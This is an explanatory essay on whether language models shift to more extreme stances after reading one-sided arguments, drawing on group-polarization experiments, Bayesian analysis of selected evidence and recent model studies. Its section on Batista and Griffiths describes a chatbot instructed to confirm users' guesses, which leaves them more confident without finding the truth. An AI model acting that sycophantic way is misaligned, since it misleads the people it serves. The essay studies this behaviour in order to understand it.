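# Why language models may overshoot toward extreme positions under one-sided input

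## Group polarization and how a model uses its context

A language model can answer the same question differently depending on the text that comes before it. Suppose someone asks a model how far it agrees that governments should ban single-use plastics, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and it answers 65, which is mild support. When the person pastes in ten arguments for the ban and none against it, then asks again, the model answers 85.

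It is hard to say offhand whether that is a mistake. Ten arguments are some evidence, and a reader who learned something from them could sensibly favor the ban more strongly. But the person picked all ten from one side, and nobody doubted that ten arguments for a ban existed. The question is whether language models overshoot in cases like this, moving beyond what the arguments advocate or what the evidence warrants, and if so, why.

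The ten arguments are one-sided input, meaning text that argues for only one position on a disputed question. The first answer, 65, is the model's baseline stance. Both answers are called stated stances, a term that leaves open whether the model believes anything. The move from 65 to 85 is an extremity shift because the stance becomes more extreme on the side where it started.

Social psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since the 1960s. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, the group's average position tends to move further in that direction. This is called group polarization, although the group does not split into two poles.

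### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research began with an MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961). Stoner gave management students a set of dilemmas about other people's lives. In a typical one, an engineer with a safe job on a modest salary gets an offer from a new company that pays more but may fail. The student names the lowest probability of the company's success at which the engineer should accept, so "3 in 10" is a bolder answer than "7 in 10". The students first answered alone, then discussed each dilemma in a group and agreed on a single answer.

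Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, another early study with twelve such dilemmas, set out to learn whether groups become more conservative, become more daring or simply average their members' views. In Stoner's experiment, they became more daring. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, a law review essay on group polarization, reports that twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward risk, and that the members' private opinions did too. Other researchers soon repeated the result with groups of men and groups of women, and it became known as the risky shift.

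The name soon stopped fitting, because some dilemmas reliably push groups toward caution. Sunstein's examples are deciding whether to marry and deciding whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. In Stoner's own data, the largest shifts came on dilemmas where members had started well toward the risky end, and dilemmas that started near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all. The same pattern accounts for a difference between countries that might otherwise look cultural. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, reports that American groups shift toward risk and Taiwanese groups toward caution, and explains this by the Americans starting out risk-seeking and the Taiwanese risk-averse. Discussion moves a group further toward the side it already favoured, so the median opinion beforehand is the best predictor of the shift's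 direction.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the effect in attitudes unrelated to risk in *The group as a polarizer of attitudes* (1969). They asked French students to rate their agreement with statements about President de Gaulle and, in a second experiment, about Americans, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The students rated the statements alone, discussed each one as a group until everybody agreed on a rating, and then rated them alone again. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review of the first ten published studies by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages. Attitudes to de Gaulle went from 0.90 to 1.18, and attitudes to Americans from −0.61 to −1.09. A third experiment asked students to judge how favourable each statement was to de Gaulle, from 1 to 7, instead of giving their own opinion. The average rose from 5.53 to 5.91 for statements they had judged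 favourable and fell from 2.25 to 1.88 for unfavourable ones. The shifts lasted into the final private ratings, so the students were not merely giving way to finish the discussion.

These shifts were modest, and the students ended up closer to neutral than to either end of the scale on both de Gaulle and Americans. In this literature, "extreme" means further from the midpoint of the experimenter's scale, and Sunstein notes that it need not mean extreme by any outside standard.

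Two explanations have dominated since. Persuasive arguments theory holds that discussion exposes people to new and valid arguments, most of which favour the side they already lean to. Social comparison theory holds that people want to be at least as far as their peers in the direction the group values, and adjust their positions when they learn where their peers stand. Conformity alone can't explain a real shift, because people who only conformed would converge on their starting average.

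However, some of the evidence may be weaker than it looks, because a group's average can become more extreme without any member's opinion doing so. Lamm and colleagues give an example with four people on a scale from −5 to +5. They start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of 1.5. After the discussion, the dissenter has moved from −2 to 0 and the others have stayed put. The average is now 2.0, so the group has polarized, but nobody has moved further from neutral, and the members' average distance from neutral has dropped from 2.5 to 2.0. The review attributes a large part of the early findings to dissenters moving toward the majority in this way. It makes an exception for a 1971 study by David Myers and George Bishop, in which individual positions did become more extreme. Myers and Bishop used only issues on which their participants already leaned clearly one way, and on average 76% of the arguments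 in the discussions favoured that side. This is the early human experiment most similar to the plastics case.

More recently, Turner (2021), in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*, calls the de Gaulle result a plausibly false detection, because people cannot record opinions beyond the ends of a rating scale. If two people's real opinions of de Gaulle are 4 and 0 but the scale stops at 3, they write down 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. If they then talk and both settle on 2, the recorded average rises by half a point while the real average stays the same. Turner shows that opinions with a constant underlying average of 1.2, widely spread before discussion and close together after it, could produce a rise like the one Moscovici and Zavalloni recorded. This does not prove that their students merely converged, but it makes a shift of 0.28 points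 a poor standard for what a language model ought to do.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one of them, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. Long answers come about in the same way as short ones, one token at a time. Written as a formula, the probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

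$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The important part is what stands to the right of the bar. Each token depends on everything before it.

Because of the randomness, a model that answers 65 once may answer 70 or 45 the next time. Its baseline stance is therefore a spread of answers, and an experimenter has to ask many times to measure it. As with the lone dissenter, if one-sided input only removes the occasional 45, the average goes up even though the model never gives a more extreme answer than before.

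A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents the user has pasted in, and the model's own earlier replies. Markers show where one speaker stops and another begins, but all the text forms a single sequence, and any part of it can affect the next token. So the ten arguments about plastics enter the calculation the same way the question does.

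How the model uses its context depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that define its calculation. Training sets these numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, including books, news, encyclopedias and forum arguments. At each position it predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. To predict the text of people who argue about plastics, for example, the model has to learn a good deal about what they say, including how someone who has just made three points in favour is likely to go on.

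After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage of training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it on examples of good replies. Then, in the classic form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. No such check exists for whether to ban plastics, so the model's habits on disputed questions, including the baseline of 65, come largely from its pretraining text and from how people or other models scored its answers.

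After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. (A developer may train the model further and release a new version, but that happens outside the conversation.) The ten arguments change none of them. If the answer goes from 65 to 85 by more than chance, the cause has to lie in the context. This kind of revision is in-context updating, and Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write it compactly. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $c$ for the accumulated context, the shift is

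$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty context.

Starting a new conversation without the arguments therefore restores the original spread of answers. Moscovici and Zavalloni's students, in contrast, kept their new opinions in the last private rating. An assistant's memory feature typically works by putting stored notes back into the context, so it also influences answers through the context. Models are more convenient than people for repeated trials because people remember earlier discussions. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question after ten arguments for the ban, after ten against it and after ten pages about gardening, without any trial affecting the others.

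Geng and colleagues used a before-and-after design much like the one from 1969. They asked several models a question, had them debate, undergo persuasion, read or do research, and then asked the question again. GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political questions after it read texts from the opposing side. But these figures describe models giving up a position rather than pushing one they already hold further. The study's 0-to-100 agreement measure counts movement away from the initial stance as positive, so the plastics model's move from 65 to 85 would score −20 and count as a failed attempt at persuasion.

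### Arguments the model has met before

The comparison between people and models is weakest on novelty. A French student in 1969 could hear a new argument about de Gaulle during the discussion. Lamm and colleagues expect this to be common. They think many of the majority's arguments will be repetitive, but some will be new to one member or another, and a few may be new to everyone. New arguments are a good reason to change one's mind, and persuasive arguments theory relies on them.

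A language model's pretraining data probably included most of the arguments for and against banning single-use plastics many times over. If the model's baseline of 65 already took all of them into account, ten more repetitions would add almost no information and should hardly change the answer. A jump to 85 would then need another explanation. The model might, for instance, be matching what the user seems to want or continuing in the voice of the advocates who wrote the arguments.

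Even if an argument has left traces in a model's weights, it may play no part when the model produces a two-digit number. Pasting the argument into the context may make the model use it for the first time, much as a reminder can change the mind of someone who already knew a fact. Some movement would then be sensible, though a reminder of only one side of the case is a weak reason for a large shift. A model cannot have seen some arguments before, such as those that rest on a private document or on events after its training, and with these it is in much the same position as the student. An experiment that compared familiar arguments with new ones of equal strength could help separate the two possibilities. If only the new arguments moved the model, that would suggest it was learning from information. If both kinds moved it equally, novelty could not be the main reason.

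## What would count as overshooting

The two limits that a model might overshoot, the position its input advocates and the position the evidence warrants, can lie far apart.

### Five positions on one scale

Take a scale from −3 (strongly against the ban) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (strongly for it). Five positions on it matter:

- The baseline stance is the model's average answer with no arguments in the context.
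- The stance after input is its average answer with the one-sided text in the context.
- The advocated position is where the author of the text wants the reader to end up.
- The balanced stance is the model's average answer after an equally long set of arguments, half from each side.
- The warranted stance is the position the evidence supports, given what the reader already knew and how the arguments reached the reader.

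An experimenter can measure the baseline, the stance after input and the balanced stance by asking the model many times. Placing the advocated position on the scale takes judgment. An article arguing for a small charge on carrier bags belongs nearer to 0 than one arguing for a total ban, but a list of the drawbacks of plastic has no stated position, so someone has to assign it one. The warranted stance is the hardest to determine, because nobody knows it for most disputed questions.

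The balanced stance helps check whether one-sidedness matters. A model that goes from +1 to +2 after ten arguments for the ban might also go to +2 after five for and five against, perhaps because any long discussion of plastic waste makes the problem look more serious. The balanced stance can also stand in for the warranted stance, but only where both sides have about equally good arguments. Five arguments each way on whether the Earth is flat would be a badly skewed sample.

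With these positions fixed, several results that all look like "the model moved" come apart:

| Baseline | After input | Advocated | Warranted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | Persuasion across the midpoint, to a less extreme stance |
| +1 | +2 | +3 | +2 | Extremity shift without overshoot |
| +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 | Extremity shift and overshoot of the warrant |
| +1 | +3 | +2 | +3 | Extremity shift and overshoot of the source |
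| +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 | Extremity shift and overshoot of both |

The model that changed sides moved further than any other in the table, but it ended closer to neutral than it began. A model that starts at +1 can go too far even if it stops short of an advocate at +3, if the text gives it no good reason to move. A model can also be right to move past an advocate at +2, as explained below.

### How far a rational reader should move

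For a question of fact, probability theory gives an exact answer. Suppose a reader starts by giving a probability of 0.60 to the claim that a ban would reduce litter on a country's beaches, then reads five arguments for the claim. The strength of an argument is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reader would be to come across it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose each argument has a ratio of 1.5, which is mild support.

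Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.60 means odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. If the arguments are independent of one another, their ratios multiply:

$$\text{posterior odds} = 1.5 \times 1.5^5 \approx 11.4$$

Odds of 11.4 correspond to a probability of about 0.92.

Now suppose that four of the five arguments rest on the same survey of beaches, so the five count as two independent arguments. The odds become $1.5 \times 1.5^2 \approx 3.4$, and the probability is about 0.77.

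Finally, suppose a campaigner for the ban wrote the list and would have found five arguments this good whether or not a ban reduces litter. The reader would see such a list either way, so the whole list has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.60. In an intermediate case, the campaigner would find five such arguments nine times in ten if the claim is true and six times in ten if it is false. The whole list then has a ratio of 1.5, so it counts as a single argument and raises the probability to 0.69.

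The text could be identical in all of these cases, so the warranted stance depends partly on where the text came from. A model often isn't told the source explicitly, although ten arguments for a ban and none against are a fairly strong hint that an advocate chose them. A reader who misses the hint and goes to 0.92 anyway is showing selection neglect, which means treating an advocate's selection as a fair sample of all arguments.

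An argument can still have value when it comes from an advocate. A valid proof is equally convincing whoever supplies it, because nobody can validly prove a false theorem. The advocate's involvement should reduce an argument's weight most when arguments of that kind can always be found for either side. A weak argument from a motivated campaigner can even be a reason to doubt the claim it supports, because if it is the campaigner's best, there may be nothing better to find. Brown University (2011) described research by Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow in which people who read weak evidence for a prediction could judge the prediction less likely than if they had read none. This is logical for readers who assume that the writer chose the best evidence available, although Brown described it as "defying logic".

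The calculation works less well for deciding whether to support the ban. Someone may be 92% sure that a ban would reduce litter and still oppose it because of the cost, and Bayes' rule can't determine how much clean beaches are worth. Policy questions may therefore have no single warranted stance, so experimenters have to rely on comparisons such as the balanced one.

### Readers who know they have heard only one side

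People often fail to make the discount even when they know they should. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes adapted from real cases. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing after he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. One group read both sides' arguments and voted for a side. The other students read either the background alone or the background plus one side's arguments, and estimated how many of 20 voters would favour the plaintiff. The researchers told them repeatedly that the voters had read both sides. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background and were fairly easy to predict from it.

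Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who had read both sides predicted 11.3. The one-sided readers were also more confident, although they had more reason to be unsure. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave one 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides. The bias was largest in close cases, where both sides had strong arguments. In a later experiment, which used videos of actors playing the lawyers and speaking for almost four minutes each, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes.

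How wrong these predictions look depends on the comparison. Compared with the predictions of students who read both sides, each one-sided group's predictions leaned toward the side it had read. But compared with the actual votes, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments overestimated the plaintiff's share by 13 percentage points, while those who read only the defendant's were off by 1. Students who read both sides also overestimated it, by 9 points, so the defendant-only group was close because its bias happened to offset this general overestimate.

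In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the participants to rate, before predicting, whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The participants rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so they had mostly failed to consider the other side's case, rather than assuming it was poor.

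*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found a similar result using numbers instead of arguments, so the right answer could be calculated exactly. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, adding others to reach three if there were fewer, and withheld the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

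Suppose someone guesses "above" and sees 110, 130, 130 and 150, which average 130. The two hidden numbers must both be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate for all six is 110. Anyone who answers 130 has overshot what the evidence supports by 20 points. Of the participants with a stable way of answering, 87% either corrected exactly for the hidden numbers or ignored them. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers reduced this neglect by about half.

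Language models can take the same kind of test, and there is already some evidence of a related weakness. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models read records about two groups and then chose between them. In seven of eight settings, they tended to pick the group with more records, even though the smaller group had a higher rate of positive ones. When the groups had equal numbers of records, the models favoured the one with the higher rate in seven of eight settings. So they could use the rate, but a larger amount of evidence often outweighed it. The task did not involve arguments for a position, but the same tendency would make a long one-sided list more persuasive than it should be.

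### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

Selection causes a different kind of harm when someone picks evidence to match a belief that has already been stated. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out the consequences for a person who talks to an overly agreeable chatbot. The same mathematics applies when a user selects the evidence for a model.

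The person has seen some data $d_0$ and gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. They pick one hypothesis, $h^*$, in proportion to these probabilities, tell the chatbot about it and receive a new example, $d_1$. An impartial chatbot would draw the example from the way the world really works. After enough such examples the person would settle on the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses they were considering. An agreeable chatbot instead draws from $p(d \mid h^*)$, so it supplies the kind of example one would expect if $h^*$ were true. The person doesn't know this and updates in the normal way:

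$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

This is circular. The person's belief in $h^*$ produced the example, and the example now counts as support for $h^*$. To see how little the person can learn, average the new belief over all the hypotheses they might have named and all the examples they might have received:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)] = \int \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\, p(h' \mid d_0)} \left( \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\, p(h^* \mid d_0) \right) dd_1 = p(h \mid d_0)$$

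The sum in large brackets equals the denominator, so the two cancel. What remains is the belief the person had before the conversation.

That holds on average, and for an individual it is worse. Suppose the early data lead everybody to give the beach claim a probability of 0.60. Six people in ten tell the chatbot that the claim is true, and four say it is false. After enough agreeable examples, each person is nearly certain of the answer they gave. The average is still 0.60, but everybody is more certain than the evidence warrants. Each person's updates were also predictable, since they always went toward the hypothesis that person had named. A rational reader's updates are not predictable in this way. The Martingale Score tests language models' reasoning against this principle, while a framework called BASIL measures sycophancy by comparing models' revisions with Bayes' rule.

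Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, one at a time. Someone who proposed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. When the chatbot had instructions to confirm guesses, 8.4% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. Among people who received random even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

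The confirming chatbot had instructions to give only sequences that obeyed the real rule, so it could mislead people without giving them any false examples. The evidence here rests mostly on the comparison with random numbers, because the difference between the confirming chatbot, which led 8.4% of people to the rule, and one that set out to contradict their guesses, which led 14.1% to it, could easily be chance. The puzzle is also abstract, and nobody had a stake in it. Still, a user who favours a plastics ban and pastes in only arguments for it puts the model in much the same position as these participants.

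### When the extreme answer is right

None of this makes it wrong in itself to end up at an extreme, or even beyond everyone one has listened to. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, show why with a simple model. Several people want to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the damages in a lawsuit, measured so that their best guess is 0 before they have any information. That starting guess has precision $P_0$ (precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means less uncertainty). Each person $i$ then gets a private clue $S_i$, which is the true value plus some random error of precision $P_1$. One clue is thin evidence, so a sensible person moves only part of the way toward it. People who pool $I$ independent clues should move further:

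$$\text{alone: } \frac{P_1 S_i}{P_0 + P_1} \qquad \text{together: } \frac{P_1 \sum_i S_i}{P_0 + I P_1}$$

Suppose three people have clues of 0, 1 and 2, with $P_0 = 4$ and $P_1 = 1$. Their separate estimates are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Together they estimate 3/7, or about 0.43, which is more extreme than any of the separate estimates. Each person was cautious because they had little evidence, and having three clues justifies less caution. By the same reasoning, a model could be right to answer +1.5 after reading three experts who each cautiously favour a ban at +1, based on separate research.

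Whether a shift counts as overshooting depends mainly on whether the clues really are separate. Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that they usually are. In a Colorado experiment they cite, liberals from Boulder moved left and conservatives from Colorado Springs moved right after discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, although the discussions often contained little or nothing new. Glaeser and Sunstein use the term "Credulous Bayesians" for people who treat what others say in such discussions as unbiased, independent evidence.

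The same model puts a number on the mistake. If a share $\nu$ of the variance in the clues' errors is common to everyone, the correct pooled estimate is

$$\frac{P_1 \sum_i S_i}{(1 + (I-1)\nu) P_0 + I P_1}$$

If half the error variance is shared, the three people above should estimate 3/11, or about 0.27. If they ignore the overlap, they still estimate 0.43. When enough of the error is shared and people are credulous enough, adding more of them to the group makes its estimate less accurate. Twenty articles that all trace back to one press release could make a model's estimate less accurate in the same way.

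Showing that a model's position is more extreme than its source's therefore doesn't show that the model made an error. A position more extreme than the evidence warrants is always an error, but to show it, an experimenter must control where the arguments came from, as in Enke's number task, or at least make a fair comparison with the other side.

### Measurement traps

Even with a good reference point, the form of the question can hide an extremity shift or create a false one. Yes-or-no questions hide the shift. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models three to seven short arguments for one side of each of 30 disputed questions. Each model answered each question 50 times with yes or no, or in other versions with "I agree" or "I disagree", and Cisneros-Velarde kept only the majority answer for analysis.

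A model therefore counts as having changed its mind if it goes from 24 yeses out of 50 to 26, but not if it goes from 26 to 50. When Llama 3.3 70B read the arguments in a single paragraph, the number of questions with a majority of yeses rose from 3 to 13, and the number with a majority of noes fell from 27 to 17. This is good evidence that the arguments moved answers across the midpoint, which is what Cisneros-Velarde set out to study, but it can't show whether a model that already agreed came to agree more strongly.

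Counting only a model's majority answer to each question can also make the model look more extreme than it is. If a model answers yes 60% of the time on each of 30 questions, it leans only mildly toward yes, but the majority count is 30 out of 30. Researchers get the same result if they turn off the randomness in a model's answers, because the model then gives its most likely answer every time.

Numerical scales raise the same ceiling problem here as in the research on groups. Turner checked 60 experimental conditions from ten influential studies of group polarization and found that in 55 of them, people could have produced the reported shift by converging on an unchanged average. The original data were not available, so this doesn't show that the 55 findings are false. Two of the studies that held up best had used 18-point scales. A language model's repeated answers could create the same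 illusion of a shift by becoming more alike. Turner recommends using a statistical model that allows for the cut-offs in the scale.

Ceilings can also hide a real shift. A model that starts at +3, the top of the scale, can't move any higher, and if the input advocates +3, the model can't overshoot it. A fair test needs a moderate baseline and a moderate advocate, such as an article that argues for +1. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) started the participants in its simulated discussions with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 because that spread left the most room for the result to move in either direction. In the baseline runs with that spread, the groups did not polarize, and their consensus ended up 0.58 points closer to the centre.

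Forceful wording can mislead whoever judges how extreme a model's prose answer is. "We absolutely must put a small charge on carrier bags" states a moderate position emphatically, while "there may be a case for banning all plastic packaging" states an extreme one mildly. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020), a mathematical account of group discussion, separates position from wording by giving each person both a policy position and a rhetorical position. Without a separation like this, an experimenter could easily mistake a model that has picked up the campaigners' tone for one that has adopted a more extreme policy. Confidence also needs its own measurement, because a model can become much surer of +1 without moving to +2.

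## How far models move after one-sided input

Researchers studying how arguments affect language models have mostly tested whether a model will give up a position, so they have given it arguments against its first answer. These experiments can detect persuasion or convergence, but they are poorly suited to detecting an extremity shift, because that requires giving the model arguments for the side it already favors. Only a few experiments have done this.

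### Arguments against the model's position

The 54.7% shift that Geng and colleagues measured in GPT-5 came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, which were requests that one model agreed to answer and another refused. For the dilemmas, the researchers took 39 moral principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had a language model write new questions based on them. Two models from different developers then took opposite sides and argued for ten rounds. In the debate version, both could argue however they liked. In the persuasion version, one model tried to persuade the other using a single technique, such as supplying relevant facts or appealing to empathy. Afterwards the models chose between the same two statements as before, and 54.7% of GPT-5's answers switched.

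Facts had the largest effect on GPT-5, which switched 72.7% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 switched only 24.9% after debate and 27.2% after facts. DeepSeek V3.1 switched more often after free debate (44.4%) than after facts (37.8%). These shares would probably be lower for an ordinary set of questions, because Geng and colleagues deliberately picked ones on which models tend to disagree.

The researchers also tested whether the models acted on their new positions. A model that says it supports veganism, for instance, might still book a non-vegan restaurant. They gave the models tasks to complete with made-up software tools, and another model judged which side each choice favoured. GPT-5's choices switched 40.6% of the time after debate, somewhat less often than its statements. Claude Sonnet 4's choices switched 40.0% of the time, far more often than its statements. Statements changed mostly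 in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. The movement therefore goes beyond polite agreement, but neither measure can replace the other.

Besides making the two-way choice, the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and movement away from the initial stance counted as positive:

$$d_{\text{rescale}} = s \cdot (y_{\text{post}} - y_{\text{init}}), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } y_{\text{init}} < 50 \\ -1 & \text{if } y_{\text{init}} > 50 \end{cases}$$

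GPT-5's average after debate was 29.2, a large movement away from its initial stances. The same average would result if every answer moved 29 points toward the other side, or if half moved 70 points that way and the other half became 12 points more extreme. Shifts toward a more extreme version of the initial stance lower the average but can't be identified from it. Such shifts would also have been surprising here, since the other model always argued against that stance. The score also leaves out the other model's position, so it can't show whether GPT-5 overshot it. The experiment does show persuasion, often across the midpoint.

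Human opponents can also move a model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 266 participants one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. A control group read a statement opposing their view. The others debated GPT-4o, which was instructed to start on the opposite side, for at least ten minutes. In about half of these conversations, the model also had personal details about the participant. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the model gave a rating at the end based on the conversation. The researchers converted all ratings to a five-point scale.

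People's ratings changed by 0.87 points on average after debating the ordinary chatbot, only slightly more than the 0.75 in the control group. The ordinary chatbot moved by 1.19 points and the one with personal details by 1.48. In the ordinary version, the gap between person and model narrowed from 3.46 points to 1.71. The model moved so far that the two sides swapped places in only one of 166 conversations. On average, it converged toward the user's position and stopped around neutral.

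Two positions on a five-point scale can be at most 4 points apart, though, so a starting gap of 3.46 means that most participants were at or near one end, where the model had little or no room to overshoot them. Jiang and colleagues also assigned the model its starting position and did not measure what it would have said without that assignment, so some of its retreat may have been a return to its baseline.

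### Reading without a persuader

In the other half of their study, Geng and colleagues tested models without an opponent. Six models read texts by or about political and historical figures, seven of them conservative-leaning and seven progressive-leaning, each cut off at 80,000 words. The models answered 51 political questions before and after reading, including one about banning single-use plastics. The share of answers that switched ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 27.2% for Grok 4. The share was lower when the models searched the web for material themselves, at 1.7% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research software tends to keep short excerpts and summaries instead of long texts.

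Some answers switched away from the text's position. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to 21.6% of the questions. Conservative texts raised that share by 7.2 points, and progressive texts lowered it by 1.4. On average, answers moved a net 4.3 points toward the text, although 13.5% of them switched. Most of the switches therefore cancelled each other out, which would happen if many of them came from the ordinary randomness in a model's answers. This makes the headline percentages a better measure of how unstable the answers are than of how much the texts influence them.

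Progressive texts had little effect on GPT-5, which already gave progressive answers to nearly four in five questions. Geng and colleagues point out that this left less room to move in that direction. On questions where the model had already given the progressive answer, it could not move any further, because it had only two options and could not choose "support" more strongly. The study used a graded scale when it argued against the model's position but a two-option choice for the same-side texts, so neither part could have detected an extremity shift.

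They also varied the amount of reading, from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two conservative books, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and *The Conservative Mind*, longer reading generally changed more answers. With two progressive ones, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* and *Development as Freedom*, any change usually came early, and more reading added little. The researchers had picked these four books because they produced visible changes, so the comparison is about how a shift builds up where there is one. (Blanking out the sentences closest to a question's topic did not reliably reduce the shift.)

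### The same arguments whatever the model thinks

Another approach is to give every model arguments for and against every statement, regardless of where it stands. Some of the arguments will then support what the model already said. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, did this with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz about political views. GPT-4 wrote one argument for each statement and one against it. Four models rated the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), ten times each with different wordings. The prompt asked for the "correct opinion", because models refused less often than when asked for their own. These are the average ratings when the argument came with the question:

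| Model | No argument | Argument against | Argument for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | −1.04 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.39 | −0.53 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | +0.07 | +0.57 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | −0.58 | +0.79 |

Command R and Mistral leaned slightly toward disagreement, and arguments against the statements moved them further in that direction, which looks like an extremity shift. DeepSeek-R1 leaned toward agreement, and arguments for the statements did not move it. Llama 3.2 moved toward agreement after arguments against the statements. In a second version, where it gave its own answer before seeing the argument, it moved toward disagreement as expected, from −0.29 to −0.62.

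However, each figure is an average over 62 statements, so it can move further from neutral without any single answer becoming more extreme, as in the case of the lone dissenter. Suppose a model agrees mildly with four statements out of ten (+1) and disagrees mildly with the other six (−1), for an average of −0.2. If arguments against the statements lead it to disagree mildly with those four too, the average drops to −1, but no answer is further from neutral than before.

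Kaur also published the variance of the ratings, which allows a rough check. The average squared distance from neutral is the variance plus the square of the mean:

$$\overline{x^2} = \text{variance} + \text{mean}^2$$

Command R's mean squared answer (the variance plus the squared mean) fell from 2.18 + 0.38² ≈ 2.32 without arguments to 0.92 + 1.04² ≈ 2.00 with arguments against. Its answers became slightly less extreme overall, even though their average moved away from zero. The same holds for Llama 3.2 and Mistral, and for all three models with arguments on either side. Only DeepSeek-R1's value rose, from 0.48 to 0.55 after arguments against and to 0.61 after arguments for. This check assumes that the variances include the spread across statements, not just across repeats of one statement. If so, three of the four models mostly changed sides on statements where the argument opposed them,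 and only DeepSeek-R1 may have become slightly more extreme.

The models' answers hardly moved on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but changed easily on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. Kaur also ran the test with arguments that people had rated for quality, and reports that an argument's strength affected how often answers moved in its direction. The main text gives no figures for this, so it is hard to say how much strength matters.

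*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) includes the balanced comparison that the studies above lack. It uses 107 disputed issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand human-written arguments. Models chose between two positions after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered on all the issues, and four more answered on the ten where the first five disagreed most. Each model gave 90 answers per issue in each setting.

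The clearest case is Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues. Without arguments, it was split evenly. After reading only arguments for taking them down, it favoured doing so every time, and after reading only arguments for keeping them, it favoured keeping them 97.2% of the time. When it read three arguments for one side and one for the other, it moved only part of the way. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, in 100% of its answers after reading only arguments against it, but in only 6.7% when one argument in favour was added. This swing is hard to explain if a model just weighs up all the arguments it has read, because one argument out of four should not outweigh the other three.

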